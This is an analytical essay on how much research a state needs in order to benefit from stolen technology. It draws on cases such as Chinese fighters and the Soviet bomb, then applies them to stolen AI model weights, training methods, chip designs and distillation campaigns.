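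China's aircraft have improved since then. At the 2021 air show, J-20s flew with Chinese engines, and in November 2024 China displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A. This progress counts against the more pessimistic forecasts that Gilli and Gilli quoted, including one that China was unlikely to narrow the gap in engines in the near term. It doesn't refute their account of why copying is hard, because they expected a copier to succeed only after long and expensive work of its own, which China did. A rival that produced an equally good fighter quickly and cheaply from stolen plans would be much stronger evidence against them. The new aircraft also don't show that China has matched the F-22, because outsiders can't measure how visible either country's fighters are to radar in combat.

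### From stolen data to a finished weapon

Even a technically able state can waste what it steals. Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the process into acquisition, absorption and application. Hackers have to obtain the data. Government agencies and companies then have to process it and get it to people who understand it, and those people have to turn it into a competitive product. Losses compound across these steps, so if a state obtains half of what it wants, understands half of that and can build half of what it understands, it ends up with an eighth.

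China has built a large organisation for the middle step. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) describes an official strategy called "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate". According to a 2006 assessment, about 400 centres with around 50,000 staff analysed foreign scientific and technical information and passed it on. Their work counts as own research, r, even though they invent nothing. Most of what they read is published openly, so China would need many of these staff even if it stole nothing.

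In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, Jon Lindsay (2015) also attributes much of the trouble to absorption. He describes Chinese cyber operators as having more information than they can handle and working in a bureaucracy whose compartments don't share it. He argues that China had difficulty turning even legitimately obtained foreign data into a competitive advantage, and stolen data came in petabytes. He thinks absorption is hardest for the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft. Some of these problems are organisational, so hiring more scientists wouldn't solve them.

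Tai Ming Cheung sees a major bottleneck at a later stage, when technology is applied. As of 2014, China's defence industry lacked the advanced manufacturing needed to make high-technology products precisely. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with propellers.

Cheung is more positive than Lindsay about what China gained from foreign technology as a whole. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China gained access to its defence factories, scientists and engineers. Cheung thinks this may have helped parts of China's defence industry advance by one or more generations, with fighter aircraft among the main beneficiaries. Some of the access was authorised and some wasn't, so theft can't explain all the progress. But these large gains came when China could learn from people as well as documents, which suggests that access to people mattered.

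Lindsay and Cheung doubted that hacking gave China a meaningful strategic advantage, and thought that relying on it too heavily could hold China back. They reasoned mostly from how Chinese institutions worked, because outsiders rarely see which stolen file ended up in which product. Even an inefficient system can be worthwhile if theft is cheap, as it was for East Germany.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

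The Soviet atomic bomb is probably the best example of theft helping a state build something extremely complex. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had given the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions. He had also explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives compress nuclear material until it detonates. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, then decided to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his scientists skip many laborious stages of the work.

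The historian David Holloway, who studied Soviet archives and interviewed participants, thinks that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book, reports that by the best estimates the country could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. These are informed judgements about what would have happened without the theft, but all of them suggest that it sped up a bomb the Soviet Union could have built anyway.

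Soviet physicists could use the secrets because they were already working on the same problems. *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes an unpublished paper by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, who calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of nuclear material. That October, a spy sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. The two figures are close enough that a Soviet physicist could have recognised the report as serious work.

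The intelligence chief Lavrentiy Beria lacked that knowledge. He suspected that the information was a trap, and the report went unused for a year while the Soviet Union was also fighting off a German invasion. When Kurchatov finally read it in late 1942, he could tell that very good physicists had written it. He then had to share the secrets with his colleagues without revealing the source, so he suggested promising ideas at meetings and seminars, and the other physicists investigated them independently. This probably slowed the work, but it also meant that they checked stolen claims before relying on them.

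Stolen information about the hydrogen bomb was much less useful. Fuchs had described early American designs, which didn't work. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet scientists nevertheless tried to develop one of them until early 1954. Fuchs had also passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which later became central to the successful American design. The Soviet scientists didn't recognise its importance, and the Americans themselves didn't until about March 1951. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a different design by Andrei Sakharov.

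A thief that is close to the frontier may therefore steal its rival's mistakes. The formulas for absorption treat all of X as useful once a state understands it, but the hydrogen bomb designs wasted the time of anyone who spent years on them. A thief's own research helps it reject bad secrets as well as use good ones, though even excellent Soviet physicists took a long time to reject these designs.

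The bomb project also shows how easily one could misread a rise in research spending after a theft. Soviet research grew enormously, but mainly because the leadership had come to want a bomb as quickly as possible. By May 1945, Soviet intelligence had collected a great deal about the American project, yet Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved.

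Most of those people weren't doing research. About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar facilities, while the others mined or looked for uranium or worked in construction. In 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and sent it home, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This one haul may have been nearly as valuable as many of the secrets. It resembles the treasure in the appropriation models, except that only a state that could build a reactor had a use for it.

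### Which countries states spy on

A government's choice of targets is further evidence. If anyone could use stolen technology, poor countries should be eager to spy on the most advanced ones, which have the most to steal. If thieves need related expertise, they should prefer countries whose technology resembles their own. Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom?*, tested these predictions using data on state-sponsored cyber economic espionage between pairs of countries worldwide and on the complexity of each country's products. The further apart two countries were in complexity, the less likely they were to spy on each other.

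William Akoto argues that governments steal what they can use. In *Secret Cyber Wars*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he points out that plans for making solar panels are of little use to a country without factories and skilled workers. His explanation fits the East German finding that an extra document helped most in industries whose technology was close to West Germany's, but it doesn't fit the Stasi's concentration on electronics, where East Germany was especially far behind.

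The pattern could also arise because peers compete. Akoto himself stresses this explanation in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* (2025). He gives the example of SolarWorld, an American solar panel maker whose designs were stolen by hackers in 2012. Chinese companies used the designs to develop rival products, and SolarWorld lost millions in revenue. China had the factories to use the designs, as the absorption explanation requires, but its companies were also competing with SolarWorld for customers. We can't tell from this example which mattered more.

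Competition makes successful theft more damaging to the victim. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied publicly disclosed espionage against American firms from 1995 to 2024. Revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years at firms where the espionage succeeded, with no such fall at firms where it failed. A state may therefore spy on its industrial peers partly to weaken them. But commercial rivalry can't be the only motive, because East Germany spied heavily on West Germany even though the two countries' companies sold mostly in separate markets.

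An investigator could separate the two explanations by comparing countries with similar abilities that sell in different markets. If they still spy on each other often, the usefulness of the stolen technology is probably the reason. The investigator could also compare competitors in the same industry that do different amounts of research. Akoto's country-wide measure of complexity is too broad to separate the explanations, because countries that make similar products tend to have both similar skills and the same customers.

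Blocked trade is a third possible reason. Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, analysed 747,716 cases from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year. Countries under export sanctions were more likely to conduct cyberespionage against the countries that had imposed them, even after Yoo and Lee used a statistical method meant to account for spying that leads to sanctions. Governments often restrict exports to rivals that could put the technology to military use, so sanctions could encourage spying between technologically capable states even if the spying states never considered how well they could absorb what they stole.

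Part of Akoto's pattern may also have a simpler explanation. An advanced country has little reason to steal industrial secrets from a poor one, and a poor country may have few skilled hackers. The evidence is about whom states target, so it shows at most what governments expect to be useful, not what proved useful.

North Korea, one of Yoo and Lee's case studies, shows why a country's general level of technology can be a poor guide to what stolen technology it can use. Its economy is far less advanced than those of the countries it spies on, but its hackers target defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations. North Korea has spent decades building missiles and nuclear weapons, so its engineers may be able to make good use of stolen missile designs even though its factories could do little with plans for a modern car.

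## What a thief needs in order to use stolen model weights

A state can use a stolen AI model in more ways than a stolen missile design, which is mainly useful for building missiles. It can run the model as it is, adapt it to new tasks, or try to build a better one, and each use has different requirements.

| Use | Hardware | Engineers | Researchers | Difficulty of absorption, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
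| Running the model | One server for a few users, thousands of chips for a public service | A small team that can get large models working | Almost none | Low |
| Adapting it to new tasks | Somewhat more than for running it | People who have trained models before, and experts in the task | A few | Moderate |
| Building a better successor | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Large, experienced teams | Many | High |

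Nobody has measured δ for AI models, so the last column only ranks the three uses. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. None of the thefts that Toner listed in April 2026 was of weights. An intruder took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal communications in 2023, a Google employee copied files about the company's AI chips, and hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the US agencies' joint advisory in September concerned distillation.

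However, the weights are not especially safe. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. A company at that level can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop a government's hackers. A state that had already stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so we can't rule out a theft from the public record.

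The best available evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them has the same kind of file a thief would have.

### Running the model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because its size is public and it was close to the best closed models of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one evaluation of AI agents doing office work.

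K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Most take up half a byte each, but some are stored more precisely, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes. It would fit on an external hard disk, but the whole model has to be in the fast memory attached to the chips to answer questions at a useful speed. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token (about three quarters of a word), so each token involves only about 104 billion weights. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

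AMD (2026), which makes one of the chips that can run K3, calculated how the model fits on eight of them. The weights take up about 205 of the 309 gigabytes of memory on each chip, and a conversation a million tokens long takes up about 15 more. K3 can also run on chips with less memory, but it needs more of them.

| Chip | Fewest chips for one copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 |
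| NVIDIA B200 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 32 |

The H100 figure comes from Spheron, which rents out chips, and the others come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running large models. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a thief would need one server of the latest kind or four with H100s. Export controls might not prevent this, because vLLM's instruction page, *Kimi K3*, links to a version of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

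One copy of K3 can serve one person quickly. On 16 recent NVIDIA chips, it wrote 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 when a small helper model proposed words for K3 to check. Serving many people at once takes more chips because each conversation needs its own memory. Hyperstack, another company that rents out chips, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips joined by fast connections.

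How many more chips the thief needs depends on who will use the model. Suppose an intelligence agency has 10,000 analysts who each use a million tokens during an eight-hour day. Together they need about 350,000 tokens a second. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of another free program for running models, reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, the agency would need about 130 chips.

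A public service needs many more chips. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion over 24 hours in early 2025. At the reported speeds for each server, this took about 227 servers, or roughly 1,800 chips. Those models used 37 billion weights per token, so K3 would need nearly three times as much arithmetic for the same traffic and might need about 5,000 chips of the same type. A state with a few hundred chips could therefore give a stolen model to its spies and weapons designers, but not to its whole population.

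This also limits what a thief could earn from a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to one, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices.

Hardware isn't quite enough, because a thief also needs engineers who can make it work with the model's architecture. RAND's short list of what a thief needs includes only compute and the architecture. K3's predecessor, K2.5, closely resembled models that LMSYS's software could already run, so most of the software worked for it too. K3's new architecture broke most of the software's assumptions. LMSYS's engineers first got K3 to generate 44 tokens a second for one user, and needed 15 more rounds of improvements to reach 112.

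Some mistakes are also hard to notice. The LMSYS engineers used a slightly wrong formula when adding a feature to speed up K3. The model's answers still looked right, but its internal record of the conversation gradually became wrong. The engineers found the error, but a less experienced team might have concluded that the model was worse than its reputation.

Still, this work is engineering, not AI research, and a team has to do most of it only once per model. Even the first working version wrote about 33 words a second, much faster than anyone reads. The state described at the start with data-centre technicians and almost no researchers would need to find some good software engineers. It could then run the stolen model almost as well as the state with thousands of researchers, though probably later and at a higher cost per answer. In Grünfeld's version of the absorption model, the fraction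 of the technology that the state with almost no researchers gets without research would be close to 1.

### Adapting the model

A general-purpose model may not have been trained on the thief's procedures, databases or technical vocabulary. Engineers adapt it with more post-training on the thief's task.

Adapting a model can be quick. LMSYS describes a 12-hour training run that raised K3's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, from 43.3% to 76.7%. The engineers left the original weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of additional ones. The starting score is surprisingly low for a model that, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, scored 93.5% on a test of graduate-level science, so much of the improvement probably came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Users often want nothing more from adaptation, but the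 result is weak evidence of how much new ability a short training run can add.

Even a model's own developer may gain only a little on tests of broad knowledge by training it further. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3. Moonshot's researchers, who know K3 better than any thief would, made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further without changing its size.

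Adapting a stolen model requires people who have trained models before, but not the people who invented the training methods, since free software such as LMSYS's already contains the common ones. The thief may find it harder to say what a good answer looks like. For example, a navy that wants a model to interpret sonar recordings needs a collection of recordings and officers who can tell a submarine from a whale, so the relevant r is partly research on sonar. A state could therefore adapt a stolen model well in fields where it is already competent and badly in others, so it is hard to give adaptation a single value of δ.

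### What companies do with open weights

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is close to a direct test of the necessity claim, that theft is useless without research. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of these companies. It found that companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting the models because they were cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

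The chairs' case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash (a food-delivery company) and Anysphere (the maker of the programming tool Cursor). These companies used the models to help customers, write code and take inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of its assistants handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another model has summarised roughly 250,000 support cases. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

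Airbnb made a useful product with Qwen's weights, even though it doesn't build frontier models and got no help under contract from the company that built Qwen. The claim that a thief needs domestic research is therefore false for running a model and for simple kinds of adaptation, at least if "research" means research on how to build such models.

The companies had other advantages. Airbnb employs many software engineers, and it runs Qwen on computers owned by American service providers, whose staff also know how to run large models. A state trying to keep a theft secret could hardly hire an American provider to host the stolen model. The committees chose companies that were already using the models, so we can't tell from their cases how many others tried and gave up. The chairs were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had no reason to look for failures.

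Fortune (2026) reported in July that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Chinese models. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coinbase's savings help show what a thief could do only if it ran the models itself or through another host, because a company that buys tokens from a Chinese developer is using that developer's chips and engineers.

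Criminals have used open weights as well. According to public accounts cited in the House report, the hackers who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They presumably knew a lot about hacking, but they didn't need to know how to train a model.

Anysphere seems to have got more out of open weights than Airbnb did. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere said its programming model, Composer 2, performed comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, and later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. The value claim (that a state gains more from theft the more research it does) would predict this difference, since Anysphere is an AI company with staff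 who train models and a product that many programmers use. But the two companies are a poor test of the claim, because Airbnb wanted a customer-service assistant and may never have tried to make anything more ambitious.

### How far the comparison holds

Someone who downloads open weights gets a lot of help that a thief wouldn't. Before Moonshot released K3, it worked with vLLM, the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, and outside programmers so that people could run the model from the first day. Moonshot wrote the code that lets vLLM reuse earlier work on a conversation, according to a preview by vLLM (2026). K3 also came with a technical report, recommended settings and instructions for formatting questions. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would have to reconstruct much of this, and couldn't ask for help on a public forum.

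The stolen model might also be designed for chips that the thief doesn't have, since several leading AI companies or their partners develop their own (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The thief's engineers would then have to adapt the model to different hardware before they could run it efficiently.

Open releases probably also make stolen models easier to use. Thousands of engineers around the world have run models with trillions of weights, and the software they improved is free. If a closed model's architecture resembles that of an open one, a thief can start from that software, much as LMSYS did with K2.5. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the company's algorithmic secrets, and the same intruder might find the software that runs the model.

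A state may also put more work into a model than a company would. An intelligence service might assign a hundred good engineers to a stolen model for a year, which Airbnb would never do for a customer-service assistant. So the missing documentation is more likely to delay a capable state than to stop it.

### Building a better successor

Weights contain only some information about the process that produced them. Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build a model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents. The architecture may still be valuable. Moonshot credits K3's new architecture with a roughly 2.5-fold improvement over K2 in how efficiently extra scale improves the model. A thief who studied K3's structure would learn which components its designers chose, but not what data they used, which alternatives they had tried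 and rejected, or what they did when training became unstable.

Pilz and colleagues note that access to a large data centre doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because training across many chips is a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers. They also say that companies have stopped publishing what they learn. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

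A thief can skip the expensive early training by continuing to train the stolen model. This works for small upgrades, such as the one from K3 to K3.1 Pro. But K2's weights probably wouldn't have been much use as a starting point for K3, which has nearly three times as many weights, arranged in different kinds of layers. A state that can only continue training what it has stolen may improve the model for a while, then fall behind when its rival changes the design.

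Nobody has shown that an organisation without serious research of its own can turn open weights into a new frontier model. The companies that release the strongest open models, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, have large research teams. But firms like Airbnb have no reason to try, so the absence of examples is only weak evidence that they would fail. The stronger reason to think δ is high here is that such an organisation would still lack know-how, some of it tacit, and earlier cases suggest this is hard to learn from documents alone. A stolen model that could do AI research itself might supply some of that know-how.

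### How a stolen model loses value

Stolen weights lose value as better or cheaper models appear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from June, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion weights for each token. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had reported a new model that performed about as well before post-training while using at most 16 billion. If V4-Pro had been closed and someone had stolen it in June, by September the thief would have been doing at least three times as much arithmetic per token as anyone who downloaded the newer model for free.

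According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For building such tools, a thief who stole Mythos Preview when it was new would have gained a lead of about five months over someone who simply waited. Banerjee argues more generally that frontier weights are of little extra use to a thief if open models are only a couple of months behind.

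A state that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to steal repeatedly, do research, or both. Suppose it steals the leader's best model every τ months and can use it immediately. Between thefts, it improves the stolen model at a fraction ρ of the leader's pace. A ρ of 0 means that it makes no progress of its own, and a ρ of 1 means that it keeps up. Right after a theft it isn't behind at all. After t months, the leader has made t months of progress and the thief ρt, so the thief is (1−ρ)t months behind. The gap grows steadily to (1−ρ)τ just before the next theft, which makes the average

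average lag = (1−ρ)τ/2

| Months between thefts, τ | Average lag with no research (ρ = 0) | Average lag at half the leader's pace (ρ = 0.5) | Months saved by research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For a state that steals once a year, doing research at half the leader's pace cuts the average lag by 3 months. If the state steals twice a year, the same research cuts the lag by only 1.5 months, so more frequent theft makes research less valuable. Research also makes more frequent theft less valuable. Stealing twice a year instead of once cuts the average lag by 3 months for a state that does no research, but by only 1.5 months for one that does research at half the leader's pace. Theft and research are substitutes here because both close the same gap, even though building on a stolen model takes a lot of skill.

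This conclusion assumes that each month of lag does equal harm. Pilz and colleagues point out that when AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. If being one month behind instead of two decided a cyber conflict, research could be worth a lot to a state that steals often.

Real thefts wouldn't come on a schedule. If they happen at random, on average every τ months, the average lag is (1−ρ)τ, twice as long as with evenly spaced thefts, because the thief spends much of its time in the longer gaps. With one theft a year on average, research at half the leader's pace would then shorten the average lag by 6 months instead of 3.

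Open models have the opposite effect, since they limit how far behind anyone needs to be. Suppose open models are always five months behind the frontier, and a state that does no research steals a frontier model every 12 months. It uses the stolen model for the first five months after each theft, then switches to an open one, which by then is at least as good. Theft therefore reduces its average lag by only about one month, from five months to four.

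The formula also assumes that a stolen model works on the day it arrives. If engineers need *a* months to get it running, and the state can improve it only after that, the average lag becomes *a* + (1−ρ)τ/2. Shortening the delay from three months to one cuts the lag by two months, however often the state steals. A state that steals every six months would gain less than that from research at half the leader's pace. It would do better to hire engineers to get foreign models running than researchers to improve them. Bae's model predicts this shift from inventing to exploiting.

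That advice is good only while the thefts continue. If the leader's security improved and the state stole nothing for two years, a state that did no research would fall 24 months behind, or only as far behind as the open models if those were closer to the leader. If its own research advanced at half the leader's pace, it would fall 12 months behind. It could do so only if it had kept its researchers while the thefts were succeeding.

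## What a thief needs in order to use stolen methods, designs and outputs

A thief who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights already contain the results of training. The method may be short. Toner says that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads when they move to a new employer or country.

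### A secret that fits in a sentence

In 2023, an intruder accessed OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Suppose one message had explained that a model gets better at reasoning when developers reward it for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until 2024, so a rival who understood the message could have had a head start of many months.

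The rival would still have had to make the idea work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) lists what developers find hard about this kind of training. They need a wide variety of practice problems, designed so that the model can't earn the reward by cheating. The checking programs sometimes reward wrong answers. To keep their chips busy, developers collect answers from a slightly older copy of the model than the one they are training, which distorts the training unless they correct for it. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says developers have to build the ability to solve these problems themselves.

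Thieves adapt stolen methods largely by experiment, because a method that works with one company's data, architecture and chips may fail with another's. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, says in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Copying doesn't seem to have removed the need for them. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu trail the leaders and have plenty to copy, but they still spend much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models.

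Even a company that understood a rival's method immediately would have to train a new model to benefit from it. Epoch AI supposes that this takes three months, during which the rival makes further progress. How much a thief gains also depends on how many chips it has. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a thief with few chips would have gained less from stealing it than a thief with many.

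A short secret mainly saves a thief the search for the right experiment. Copiers can sometimes succeed without stealing anything. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's appearance, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to persuade a laboratory to work on it.

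These teams were skilled, so the examples don't show that anyone could have done the same. But the examples suggest that a secret may be worth more to teams that can test an idea but wouldn't have thought of it for years than to the best teams, which would soon have found the method anyway. A team that can't run the tests gains almost nothing from a one-sentence secret. It might gain more from a complete set of training code, which leaves less to work out but is harder to steal.

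### Chip designs without a factory

In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

Even a complete chip design is of little use without an advanced factory such as TSMC's. Engineers fit a design to one factory's manufacturing process, so to use an older factory, the thief's engineers would have to redo much of the design for larger components. The resulting chip would be slower or use more power. Hiring more AI researchers wouldn't help, because the thief lacks manufacturing ability, as the Soviet Union did with its submarine propellers.

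The ideas in a design are easier to use than the design itself. Stolen files might show how Google arranges a chip's memory, for example, and a company that already designs AI chips could apply this to a chip that a domestic factory can make. This takes chip designers, so the theft complements domestic research in chip design. A state that spends heavily on AI models but hardly anything on chips would get little out of the files. The state could keep the files until it had a suitable factory, but by then the design might be years out of date.

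### What the distillation campaigns took

To distill a model, a thief collects its answers through ordinary-looking accounts and does not need to break in. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. All three targeted Claude's abilities in programming, reasoning or the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

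A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
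| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's similar claims groundless (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

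The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their value. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much for a large model. He estimates that the other two companies' exchanges in the February report totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of its training. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, it collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens in three months.

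### Ingredient or shortcut?

Toner argues that distillation can only be part of a larger training process, most often as a source of training data. The developer still needs a pre-trained model, its own or someone else's, to train on another company's answers. Training it to imitate them is relatively simple. But the best models get more and more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another company's answers can't replace them, and Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes up most of the compute at this stage.

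Beren therefore sees stolen outputs mainly as a way to get started. A model that can't solve any of the practice problems earns no rewards and learns nothing, so it helps to show it some good solutions first. But these examples aren't essential. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a version that learned to reason without them, although less efficiently and with some odd behavior.

*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation matters a great deal because it lets a laboratory improve its models more at each stage than it could alone. The paper describes how developers can use a stronger model's outputs to write training examples, demonstrate reasoning, clean up data and grade another model's answers. The gains compound because a model that starts with better examples can solve more of the practice problems,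 and so learns more from them. Developers can also use the improved model to prepare data for the next one.

Distillation also saves money. American developers pay companies such as Mercor billions of dollars for experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. CNAS says that China's equivalent industry is relatively underdeveloped, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for such data. Beren replies that China has plenty of experts, and that its laboratories use American models because they are cheaper and less trouble. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that Chinese suppliers would meet the demand if distillation became impossible. It expects the setback to be temporary and to hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies.

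Both sides could be right about what distillation replaces, because "own research" covers several kinds of spending. Stolen answers can replace some of a laboratory's spending on human experts. They can also replace compute, since American chips produce them. They are much less able to replace the researchers who decide what to ask, which answers to keep and how to combine them with the rest of the training.

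Choosing which outputs to train on takes skill, because some make the model trained on them worse. Interconnects calls using another model's outputs "fundamentally a research problem". Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that groups building open datasets have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. A laboratory with few researchers might collect 100 billion tokens from the wrong model and not know why its own model got worse.

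CNAS also argues that the companies would be making a remarkable strategic error by investing so much in distillation if it weren't paying off. Their investment is good evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost. But fraudulent accounts are cheap compared with building a data centre, so the companies might sensibly distil on a huge scale even if the answers improved their models only a little.

### How much it helps

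Epoch AI has compiled the most useful measurements. Several come from a case in which DeepSeek openly used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. On a test of graduate-level science, the distilled models matched ordinary models that had used several times as much compute in pre-training. On a mathematics test, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much. The distillation took about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than Anthropic's accusations imply.

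The difference between the two tests is a reason not to rely on either. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on a range of benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers used other improvements as well as distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the upper limit on distillation's efficiency gain in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from and only slightly worse on many benchmarks, though they do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times.

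The results for Qwen2.5 also show that the student model matters.

| Model | Weights used per token | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
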